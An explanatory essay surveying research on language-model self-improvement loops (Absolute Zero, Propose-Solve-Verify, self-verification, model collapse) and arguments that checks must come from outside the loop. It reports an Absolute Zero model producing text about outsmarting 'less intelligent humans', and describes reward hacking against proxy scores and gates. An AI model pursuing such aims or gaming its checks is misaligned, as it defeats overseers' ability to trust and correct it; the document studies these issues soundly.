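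Developers made up for the lack of a starting point by training a network to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model could continue text but did not reliably answer questions, so developers paid people to write sample answers, called demonstrations, for the network to imitate. In place of the missing rulebook, they paid people to compare pairs of answers. A second network learned to predict which answer a person would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward in further training, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

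People wrote the text for their own reasons, just as they played the games that AlphaGo copied, and it costs researchers little per item. Somebody has to pay for each demonstration and rating, however. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and that ratings may stop being informative once a model is about as good as the people who rate it.

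### Fewer ratings and demonstrations

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a model's judgments. Researchers wrote a short list of principles, which the model used to criticise and rewrite its own answers and then to judge pairs of answers. People still rated helpfulness, but for harmlessness they only had to write the list once and revise it occasionally, instead of rating each pair of answers.

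STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) reduced the need for people to write out reasoning. Models solve problems more reliably if they write intermediate steps first, but few collections of problems include such steps. In STaR, a model wrote its own steps, trained on the attempts that reached the known correct answer, and repeated the process. People supplied a few worked examples and the answer key. Only final answers were checked, so faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer was also kept.

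In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no demonstrations of reasoning. The training rewarded correct final answers, so it still needed questions with known answers, but the model developed long chains of reasoning without being shown any. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, used a small set of demonstrations because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

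### Absolute Zero: one model sets and solves the problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out to train a language model without supplied questions or answers. The same model writes coding problems as the "proposer" and attempts them as the "solver". A Python interpreter, which runs the code, checks both the problems and the solutions. The models used for comparison had each trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 curated examples.

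Every problem starts from a program p, an input i and the output o that p returns for i. For example, a program that adds up the squares of a list of numbers returns 14 for [1, 2, 3]. Each of the three task types hides a different item.

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 14.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, so [3, 2, 1] is also correct.
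- In induction, the solver sees some inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests it on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python computes the output. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. The proposer does not have to produce the answer, so it can set problems that it could not solve.

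A proposal counts as valid if its program runs in Python without an error, avoids a list of modules that could damage the machine, and gives the same output on two runs. The team supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input. The base model wrote the first tasks from that example, though Zhao and colleagues report that it could have started without it. After that, the proposer saw a few earlier tasks each time and was told to write something different.

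Training of the R1-Zero kind maximises the average of r(y, y\*) over a fixed collection of questions x with correct answers y\*, where r is 1 if the model's answer y is correct and 0 if not. In Absolute Zero the collection is no longer fixed, and the model maximises

J(θ) = E[ r(propose) + λ r(solve) ]

where θ stands for the parameters, which both roles share. E is the average over the tasks that the model proposes and the answers it then gives. The solver's reward, r(solve), is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing. (In practice the team also subtracted points for badly formatted output.)

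The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. The solver attempts each task several times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed:

r(propose) = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver never solves (s = 0), since the task may be impossible. It gets 0.75 for a task that the solver solves a quarter of the time, and 0.25 for one solved three quarters of the time. It also gets no reward for a task that the solver always solves (s = 1), because the solver has nothing left to learn from it.

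The formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875 for one success and 0 for none, so a single lucky answer can raise a task's reward from the lowest value to the highest. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried a smoother rule in which the reward is highest at a success rate of one half and drops to 0.5 at success rates of 0.25 and 0.75. This lowered the trained model's final accuracy by only 2%, so the exact shape of the reward evidently matters little.

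### Results against curated data

Zhao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table compares models with 7 billion parameters. Scores are percentages, and the overall figure is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Model | Starting model | Curated examples | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
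|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General base model, untrained | | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Coder base model, untrained | | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | General base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder base | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | Instruction-tuned | 12,000 in coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General base | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
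| PRIME-Zero | Coder base | 484,000 in mathematics and coding | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The best Absolute Zero model beat the best rival by 1.8 points overall and had a small lead in coding. In mathematics, three of the four models trained on curated mathematics problems scored higher than it did. Its overall lead was also partly due to its starting model. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general base model, and the Absolute Zero version that started from the same model finished 1.8 points behind it. Absolute Zero therefore nearly tied with models trained on curated data, which is still remarkable because it used none.

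Transfer from coding to mathematics was the larger surprise. The coder version gained 15.2 points in mathematics without practising it. Two AceCoder models, which started from the same base and trained on 22,000 curated coding examples, gained 3.6 and 4.6 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed, using the general base model. The full system scored 46.8, compared with 43.3 when it trained on deduction tasks alone and 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier tasks. When the proposer followed its instructions without any training, the score was 45.4. The base model could therefore already write useful problems when asked, and training it to choose them added only 1.4 of the 7 points gained.

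### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A model can improve on a test by learning to solve problems that were beyond it, or by more reliably solving problems it already solved sometimes. Researchers separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises the success rate on a single attempt from 2% to 50% raises the chance over 100 attempts only from 87% to almost 100%.

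Chae and colleagues applied this test to Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better than the base models when k was small and worse when k was large, though the drop at large k was not statistically significant. This fits the view that self-play mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Chae and colleagues also argue formally that training can only redistribute probability among answers the base model could already produce.

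Taken strictly, the formal argument rules out little, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string. AlphaGo Zero's first network likewise gave some probability to every legal move, and the program went from random to superhuman play. A loop can stop, however, if good answers are too rare to turn up in a practical number of attempts. A sequence of problems in which each is only slightly harder than the last might prevent this.

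The proposer supplied harder problems as training went on. Chae and colleagues sampled 800 deduction tasks from different stages and had models answer each one eight times. The models succeeded less often on later tasks and gave longer answers. But the entropy of the model being trained, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell throughout training, leaving it fewer chances of finding something new. Entropy fell more slowly when the proposer stayed fixed.

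### When the problems stop being new

The clearest evidence that proposed tasks narrow comes from R-Zero, a related system that sets mathematics questions. It has no interpreter to check answers, so the solver answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) trained R-Zero with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that the proposer soon stopped producing problems that worked differently from earlier ones. This happened at about the stage where earlier work had found the solver levelling off. Standard measures of variety, which compare wording, did not detect the narrowing.

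*R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "Diversity Illusion" and gives two causes. Problems may differ within one batch while the same kinds return in later batches, and problems with different wording may exercise the same skill. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that such systems, including Absolute Zero, commonly improve fast at first, then collapse within a few rounds as the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. Chen and colleagues cite a study which found that systems avoid collapse when they control what enters the training set and tie the reward to something real, and that they usually collapse if either control fails.

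Some later systems go back to outside material. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists R-Few, which uses labelled examples to guide the proposer and train the solver, and SPICE, which draws its questions and reference answers from documents. (Whether a loop can keep finding worthwhile problems without such help is the subject of research on open-ended learning.)

### A check that cannot accept a wrong program

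Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested both of these controls in one system in *Propose, Solve, Verify*. They used formal verification because ordinary tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. The proposer writes a specification, which states mathematically what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in the language Rust and a proof, and a tool called Verus accepts the program only if it meets the specification for every permitted input. Verus rejects some correct programs, so the team trained the solver on accepted answers and did not penalise it for rejected ones.

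The loop began with 274 specifications taken from human-written problems. The solver, a model with 3 billion parameters, made ten attempts at each. The proposer then received examples marked easy, medium, hard or impossible, according to how often the solver had succeeded, and wrote new specifications for each level. On 78 problems from outside the loop, the trained solver succeeded on its first attempt 25.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for a solver trained only on the original 274 specifications. On a second outside set, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%.

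Removing the verifier and training on every answer lowered success on the original problems the most, from 65.6% to 31.8%. Success fell to 55.0% when the proposer always saw the same examples, which made its problems more repetitive, and to 60.2% when the examples had no difficulty labels. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely, as the solver passed 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard.

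This loop had not levelled off at the sizes the team tried. Raising the number of new problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased success on the original set from 59.5% to 74.3%. Spreading the work over more rounds also helped. With 1,000 new problems in all, success was 21.0% after one round and 42.3% after five rounds of 200. Eight times as many problems is a lot for a gain of 15 points, but the extra problems take computing time rather than human hours. The verifier guarantees only that a program meets its specification. It cannot check whether the specification describes anything a person would want, and the proposer now writes most of the specifications.

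### Models that mark their own work

Most subjects have no interpreter or proof tool to check a model's solutions. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) tested whether a model could check its own. Qwen3 models were given about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and coding from an existing collection, without the answers. For each question, the model wrote eight solutions and checked each in three stages. It first guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question, then looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally judged whether the solution was correct. It repeated each check five times, and a solution entered the training set only if it passed every time.

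The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on one new mathematics competition and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another. Its average gain was 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. Using a single question about correctness, also repeated five times, reduced the average mathematics gain to 4.9 points. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at coding. The models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters also improved on average in all three subjects, though the smallest got slightly worse on one science test.

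The model evidently judged solutions better than it wrote them, at least when several checks had to agree. But Lee and Liang ran the procedure only once, so we can't tell from their result how much a model would improve over repeated rounds. They also started from models that had already been trained beyond the base stage.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared several rounds of self-training with training on true answers. The main test used puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. A program generates these puzzles with their solutions, and adding islanders makes them harder. In most runs, the models trained only on puzzles with two or three islanders but were tested on puzzles with up to eight. In the simplest version of self-training, a model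 wrote several solutions, judged each one repeatedly, and trained to prefer those it had usually called correct over those it had usually called wrong.

| Training of Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round on its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Two rounds | 43.3% |
| Three rounds | 44.1% |
| Two rounds, easy puzzles first and then harder ones with four or five islanders | 44.8% |
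| The same two stages with true answers | 53.3% |

The first round added 9.7 points, the second 2.6 and the third 0.8, so this loop levelled off well short of what the model could reach with true answers. The model did better, again reaching 53.3%, when it used its own verdicts for the easy puzzles and true answers only for the harder ones, so the first stage of true answers had been unnecessary.

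The gain depended on model size. A model with 1 billion parameters gained almost nothing. One with 12 billion, which also revised its solutions after criticising them, reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when given a round of true answers. Qi and colleagues leave open whether the gap stays this small in still larger models. Like Absolute Zero, their simplest method raised the success rate on a first attempt but hardly changed it over 32 attempts. On ordinary mathematics, where the training questions had no checkable answers, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on one standard test and 2.9 on another.

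The "true answers" in this experiment came from a puzzle generator, not from people. The gap therefore measures what a loop loses without an external signal. It gives no direct estimate of what a loop loses without human input. (Several theoretical results, which concern the check itself, try to say when such a loss is unavoidable.)

Qi and colleagues also ran the released Absolute Zero models on tests that Zhao and colleagues had not used. The two models solved 5.1% and 8.5% of the islander puzzles, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 solved 18.1%. On problems about tables of figures, the Absolute Zero models scored 68.8% and 78.5%, while Alibaba's model scored 91.9%. Qi and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, because Absolute Zero started from base models. The results still suggest that the transfer from coding to competition mathematics may not extend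 to every kind of reasoning.

### What "zero data" leaves in place

The "zero" in Absolute Zero means that people supplied none of the problems and answers used in training after the base stage. People still wrote the three task templates, the instructions to the proposer, the list of forbidden modules and the Python language. Above all, they wrote most of the text used to train the base model.

A base model can be thought of as stored human input. It already contains knowledge of programming, arithmetic and what a problem looks like, and the results depended heavily on how much of this knowledge the model started with. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a coder model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 to one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion. It added only 3.2 to Meta's Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that was weaker to begin with. The coder base model was worse at mathematics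 than the general one before training, but better afterward.

An input that people give only once, such as this stored text, need not limit the pace of improvement. Models need the text to start, but the structural position also requires that the text run out or go out of date. It is easy to imagine the text going out of date, since a model that practises only on Python programs will never learn from them who won last month's election. Learning that takes new information, some of which instruments and other programs can supply.

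Models have also begun to take over selecting human text for training. Yang and colleagues describe Craw4LLM, which ranks web addresses by their likely value for training before downloading the pages. It achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection after fetching 21% of the pages.

Oversight is a different kind of human input because it isn't meant to raise the score. During training, the Llama version of Absolute Zero produced a passage about aiming to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that a loop without human-written problems still needs people to watch for such output.

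| System | Data | Problems | Checks | Learning algorithm | Choice of results | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, as of 2022 | Human text; demonstrations | People | People's ratings, which a reward model extends | People | Reward model in training; people at release | People |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Human text; earlier human feedback | Mostly people | The model, by principles that people wrote; people's ratings for helpfulness | People | As for RLHF | People |
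| STaR, 2022 | Human text; a few worked examples | People | Answer key from people | People | Program, by the key | People |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | Human text | People | Answer key and tests from people | People | Program, by reward | People |
| Absolute Zero, 2025 | Human text; one trivial program | The model, in three templates from people | Python interpreter | People | Program, by reward | People |
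| Propose, Solve, Verify, 2025 | Human text; instruction tuning | 274 specifications from human problems, then the model | Verus, against specifications mostly from the model | People | Program, by the verifier | People |
| Self-Verified Distillation, 2026 | Human text; earlier training on reasoning | Existing collection of 88,000 questions | The model, with instructions that people wrote | People | The model's unanimous verdicts; people's validation tests | People |

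Absolute Zero set its own problems but relied on an interpreter to check its answers, while Self-Verified Distillation needed no outside checks but had to be given questions. R-Zero worked without either outside checks or supplied questions, and researchers have documented the narrowing range of self-set problems best in that system.

### The proposal to drop human text

In their essay "The Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that the most useful human data is running out and that human data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. To go beyond what a base model learns from human data, they proposed that future systems should learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods and observing what happens. Rewards should come from measurable consequences, such as a student's exam result or a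 patient's heart rate, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A user would still state the goal, and the system would learn which measurements represent it. The proposal also allows systems to start from human text.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the more radical plan. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for its investor Sequoia, Huang and Lin say the company is building a "superlearner" that finds all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. They sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." A general system would then learn without human text or demonstrations, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games.

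Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder consider synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. On that view, practising on Python puzzles that a model writes for itself is a poor substitute for learning from the world.

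Cooley, the law firm that advised Ineffable, reports in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round in April 2026, the largest of its kind in Europe, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is also investing, alongside the state-owned British Business Bank. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported in June that the company would use Google's data centres and new Nvidia chips.

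There is much less public evidence for the method. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, September 2026) describes the company's staff, funding and aims, but no trained system or experimental result. One of the recruits is Junhyuk Oh, who worked on DiscoRL's machine-found learning rules and will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. Kahn takes his arrival as a sign that the company will try to automate that research as well. Oh and two other recruits, Wojciech Czarnecki and Chris Apps, also worked on AlphaStar, whose performance fell drastically when DeepMind took away the human games. A superlearner would start with less human help than AlphaStar had, in a world with far more possible actions than StarCraft.

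## Arguments that the check must come from outside, 2023 to 2026

Any improvement loop needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, whether or not it starts from human text. AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go for this, and Absolute Zero used a Python interpreter. Since 2023 several researchers have argued that a loop cannot provide this check for itself, or not for long. Their arguments draw on learning theory, statistics and the theory of computation. These arguments support the structural position only if the check has to come from people, and they imply a limit on the pace of improvement only if people have to keep supplying it.

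### An observer outside and a proxy inside

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) considers a strictly closed loop, meaning one that receives nothing from the world after it starts. An agent learns inside the loop, and an observer outside measures the agent's performance but cannot pass the result back in. The agent therefore has to learn from a proxy inside the loop, such as a reward function or a model acting as critic. In Chojecki's terms, the observer's measurement is the external score and the proxy's is the internal score.

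1. Learning needs feedback to give it a direction.
2. In a closed system, all feedback comes from the proxy.
3. Learning can correct the agent's behaviour in the light of feedback, but it cannot correct the feedback.
4. So a closed loop improves by the observer's standard only while the proxy, as its designers set it up, goes on agreeing with the observer.

Schaul adds two more conditions, coverage and scale. Coverage means that the experience the agent produces must keep including the kinds of situation the observer cares about. A critic that never ranks a worse answer above a better one is no help if the agent never produces the better one. KataGo failed this condition because its games against itself did not include the ring attack that later beat it. Scale means enough computing power and memory, which Schaul expects to become less of an obstacle as computing grows.

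If all three conditions hold, Schaul sees no ceiling except the resources available. His example is a closed system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It contains a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a growing store of lemmas. The agent earns a point for each new proof that the checker accepts. It could learn to break hard theorems into reusable lemmas, which would let it prove more without further help. The checker is as reliable on the millionth proof as on the first, so this proxy does not drift. Schaul concedes that this is why mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

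For ordinary language, Schaul finds that none of the usual ways of training language models meets the feedback condition. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text but doesn't match what users want. Human ratings match what users want by definition, but they open the loop to outside input. A reward model trained on stored ratings keeps the loop closed, but the language model can exploit the reward model's errors, especially once its outputs no longer resemble those that people rated.

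Schaul's proposed remedy is to replace one universal critic with many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and scoring. A "meta-critic" then decides which games are worth playing. It can be less precise because it judges a whole game after seeing its effects instead of judging every answer. It is still a proxy, and Schaul leaves open whether an automatic measure such as learning progress would keep it in line with the observer. He would not rely on it for a real superintelligent system, and he expects the system's builders to check continually and probably to intervene.

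By itself, the argument shows only that an improvement loop needs a good proxy at the start. The loop needs recurring input only where the proxy drifts, and that input must come from humans only if nothing else can detect the drift.

### Copies of copies

A different argument concerns the data that a loop trains on.

1. A model that learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's outputs learns only what is in the sample.
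2. Some rare cases will be missing from the sample, and a model that copies it will never produce them again.
3. So a loop that trains only on its own outputs loses first its rare cases and then its variety.

Suppose one output in a thousand mentions an uncommon disease. A sample of 1,000 outputs will miss the disease about 37% of the time, while a sample of 10,000 will miss it only about once in 22,000 tries. Large samples therefore slow the loss of rare content but do not reverse it.

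Shumailov and colleagues reported model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. By Chen and colleagues' summary, models that trained repeatedly on their own outputs lost the rare parts of the original distribution and then degenerated. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping.

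Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turned model collapse into a claim about recursive self-improvement. Let P be the distribution of real data, Qₜ the distribution of the model's outputs in round t, and αₜ the share of fresh real data in the next training set. The next model then learns from the mixture

αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

If the share of real data, αₜ, stays constant and learning is perfect, the model approaches the true distribution P. At a share of 10%, the starting model's weight in the mixture falls below a tenth after 22 rounds. In practice, learning adds a small random error each round. The real data pull the model back towards the truth, but this pull weakens as their share shrinks, and the errors then add up like the steps of a random walk. Zenil reasoned that an autonomous system must eventually rely on its own outputs, so αₜ tends to zero and its improvement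 must fail.

The weak step is the one from a vanishing share to a vanishing supply. In Zenil's equation for the model's average, if each round adds an independent error of variance σ² and the share stays at α, the variance of the total error settles at

σ² / (2α − α²) ≈ σ² / (2α)

If the error comes only from sampling, then σ² = s²/N, where s² is the variance of a single item and N is the number of items in each round. The total becomes about s²/(2αN), and αN is simply the number of real items per round. A loop could therefore train on ever more of its own outputs, with the real share falling towards zero, and still keep its error bounded with a fixed number of real items each time. (Errors from other sources, such as imperfect optimisation, would not shrink with larger samples.)

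A later version of Zenil's paper withdraws the general claim as too strong and limits the mathematics to the particular loops it describes. It also distinguishes outside data from human data. The concern applies to loops that take more and more of their input from their own outputs, and reducing human supervision does not by itself turn a loop into one of these.

Developers do not have to run loops on their models' outputs alone. They can mix in real data, reward variety or have the model look things up. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which image generators trained successfully on their own pictures once the researchers controlled for particular kinds of error. They conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that practical systems do not have to be purely closed, and that nobody has established how little outside material is enough. The material needs to come from whatever the model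 is learning about. An instrument can supply it for chemistry, but only people can supply examples of how people now speak, which they produce whether or not anyone is training a model.

### Information and the work of finding it

The first version of Zenil's paper also argued from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that says processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. A model that trains on its own samples therefore cannot gain information about the world. This is true, but a system can become more capable without gaining information in that sense. For example, the rules of Go determine what perfect play is, but AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to get from the rules to strong play.

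Zenil later demonstrated the difference with 48 short programs, drawn from a set of 11,250, that each produce a sequence of zeros and ones. Each predictor was given the first 16 digits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network was right 54.4% of the time, little better than guessing. A method that searched for programs matching the 16 digits and averaged their predictions was right 74.8% of the time when it searched programs up to 26 bits long. Its accuracy rose as the search widened, even though it was given no more digits.

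Another experiment tested what outside checks add. Three loops started from eight digits, and each added one digit to its evidence per round for 14 rounds. The table gives the results, counting a run that never found the right program as 15 rounds.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Found the exact program | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own best guess | 53.8% | 2.1% | 14.7 |
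| The true program, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| The true program, where the loop was least certain | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

All three loops stayed consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so their internal scores could not distinguish them. The closed loop's failure follows almost directly from the design, because a program's own prediction can never contradict that program. The loops with outside answers are more informative, because a program supplied those answers and few were needed. Singling out one of 11,250 equally likely candidates takes about 13.5 yes-or-no answers, and the best loop used its eight starting digits plus about five more. Further answers would have given it no new information. A loop needs a continual supply of outside answers only if its target, like the world, changes or is too large to determine fully.

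### Judging better than generating

Most loops keep only their good outputs, and this selection can improve a model even when the model made all the data. The argument about verifiers is therefore the more serious one for current systems.

1. A loop improves by training on the better of its outputs.
2. Without an outside check, the model's own judgment decides which ones are better.
3. So the gain depends on how much better the model judges than it generates.

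*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Song, Zhang and colleagues, measures this difference as the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of a model's outputs after filtering or reweighting by the model's own evaluations, minus the average quality before. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, then accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are right, so the gap is 22 percentage points. If the model had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

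The effect of further rounds depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. If its errors are random, a second round of filtering raises the share of right answers from 82% to about 93%, and later rounds raise it further. If it always accepts the same kinds of wrong answer, the next model will produce only answers that the judge accepts, so the gap falls to zero while 18% of the answers are still wrong. The islander puzzles in Qi and colleagues' experiment look more like the second case, since each round of self-training added much less than the one before.

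A larger model does not necessarily have a useful gap. *Mind the Gap* reports tests of Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. When three ways of checking were combined, the relative gap was −1.4% for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, 9.1% at 7 billion, −5.6% at 14 billion and 6.1% at 72 billion. A negative gap means that the model's verdicts made its answers worse on average. When the model reasoned before giving a score, the results were steadier but the gains were smaller, from about zero in the smallest model to 2.5% in the largest.

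A model that judges its own output is likely to miss its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Tan and others, who found that rewards tied to a model's confidence favour its most confident mistakes. Using a different model as the judge may help only partly. Zenil compared how 26 language models predicted simple digit sequences. The part of their behaviour that no mixture of his reference programs explained correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and still at 0.29 between models from different families. He treats this result as exploratory, partly because the fitting method may itself produce some of the correlation.

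Chen and colleagues rank checks by reliability, with proof checkers at the top, followed by running code against tests, then models that have learned to judge, and finally a model's own confidence. Across the papers they surveyed, loops with more reliable checks improved more, although they present this as an impression and not a measured law. The checks at the top of the ranking cover the fewest tasks, but they run without human attention. They are valuable because their errors do not depend on the model's, and that independence can come from a compiler as well as from a person.

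### Ten rounds of self-criticism

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, tested what happens when models criticise and revise their own answers without an outside check. He ran three small models from 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) through 144 sequences of tasks in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection, with ten rounds in each. Half the sequences included a single check, such as a calculation or factual lookup, at the third round.

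The main measure was the amount of text that changed between one answer and the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a check, it fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. In sequences with a check, it rose 28%, from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 just after.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that one outside check gets a stalled loop moving forward again. But the rebound was in how much the text changed, not in how often the answers were right. A model should stop changing an answer once it is correct, so less change is not in itself a sign of failure. The better evidence for stalling is that accuracy in arithmetic and coding stayed level or fell slightly over the rounds without a check. This agrees with an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Both Chen and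 colleagues and Zhang and colleagues cite that finding.

These experiments kept the models' parameters fixed, so they concern revision, not training. They also used models far weaker than those of late 2026. The check could be as simple as running a calculation.

### No gate is right about every update

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic gate could reliably decide which changes a system should make to itself. They treat the current system and its proposed successor as programs p and q. The gate V(p, q) must always finish and return 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. The true score J measures how good a program is. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts every real improvement.

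1. A gate is a program that always finishes.
2. A proposed successor can be any program, including one that runs the gate on its own code.
3. For every gate there is a successor that is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it.
4. So no gate is both sound and complete.

The proof of the third step needs only a simple score. Let J be 1 if a program prints 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current program p prints 0, so its score is 0. Now let q be a program that computes V(p, q) and prints 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) The gate is therefore wrong whether it accepts q, which then scores 0 and is no improvement on p, or rejects q, which then scores 1 and is an improvement.

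Moser and colleagues rule out several apparent workarounds. Asking only for some improvement from a list of proposals does not help, because the program that writes the list can contain the same trick. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome successor harder to write, but it still exists.

The result is weaker than it may sound, because a loop does not need a perfect gate. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. If its proof system is sound, the machine never accepts a bad change. It misses infinitely many good ones, but a loop can still make progress if it keeps finding enough others.

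The theorem does not show that people would judge any better than a program, either. Moser and colleagues point out that it does not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computer program that always finishes. But if a successor could predict a person's verdict, it could do the opposite of that verdict too.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide what counts as an improvement, but they look inside the system for what is missing. They start from John von Neumann's idea that a machine must exceed some critical complexity to build machines at least as complex as itself. They propose that the corresponding threshold for self-improvement is introspection, a system's ability to form and use an adequate description of its own workings. They find no evidence that current language models have this ability in full. If they are right, better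 outside checks would not be enough.

### Limits that restore the guarantee, and the drift that remains

The contradiction disappears if the gate works within limits. Moser and colleagues cap the number of candidates, the time for producing each one, and the number of steps for running it. The gate can then run them all. A program designed to contradict the gate would have to run the gate inside itself. Since the gate runs candidates up to the step limit, that program would exceed the limit and score 0. The limits can grow from round to round, as long as the gate can work them out in advance.

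Real loops have time limits and finite lists of candidates, so they already meet these conditions. But the guarantee then covers only the score within those limits, which is another proxy. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score and lower the true score. The table shows their construction for ten tasks and omits versions 2 and 4.

| Version | Solved within the time limit | Solved, but too slowly | Failed | Score the gate sees | True score |
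|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each version speeds up one task at the expense of another, and the gate doesn't measure the loss because it stops timing too early. This is reward hacking, although nothing in the system is trying to deceive anyone. Something similar happens when the proxy is a model trained to predict human ratings. Chen and colleagues cite Gao and others, who found that as training raises such a model's score, true quality first rises and then falls.

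An easy remedy for the time limit is to have the gate occasionally run the tasks with a longer one, so that the slow solutions reappear and the loss becomes visible. These longer tests have to be repeated, but a program can run them. It is not known how fast a system could drift if it adapted to their schedule.

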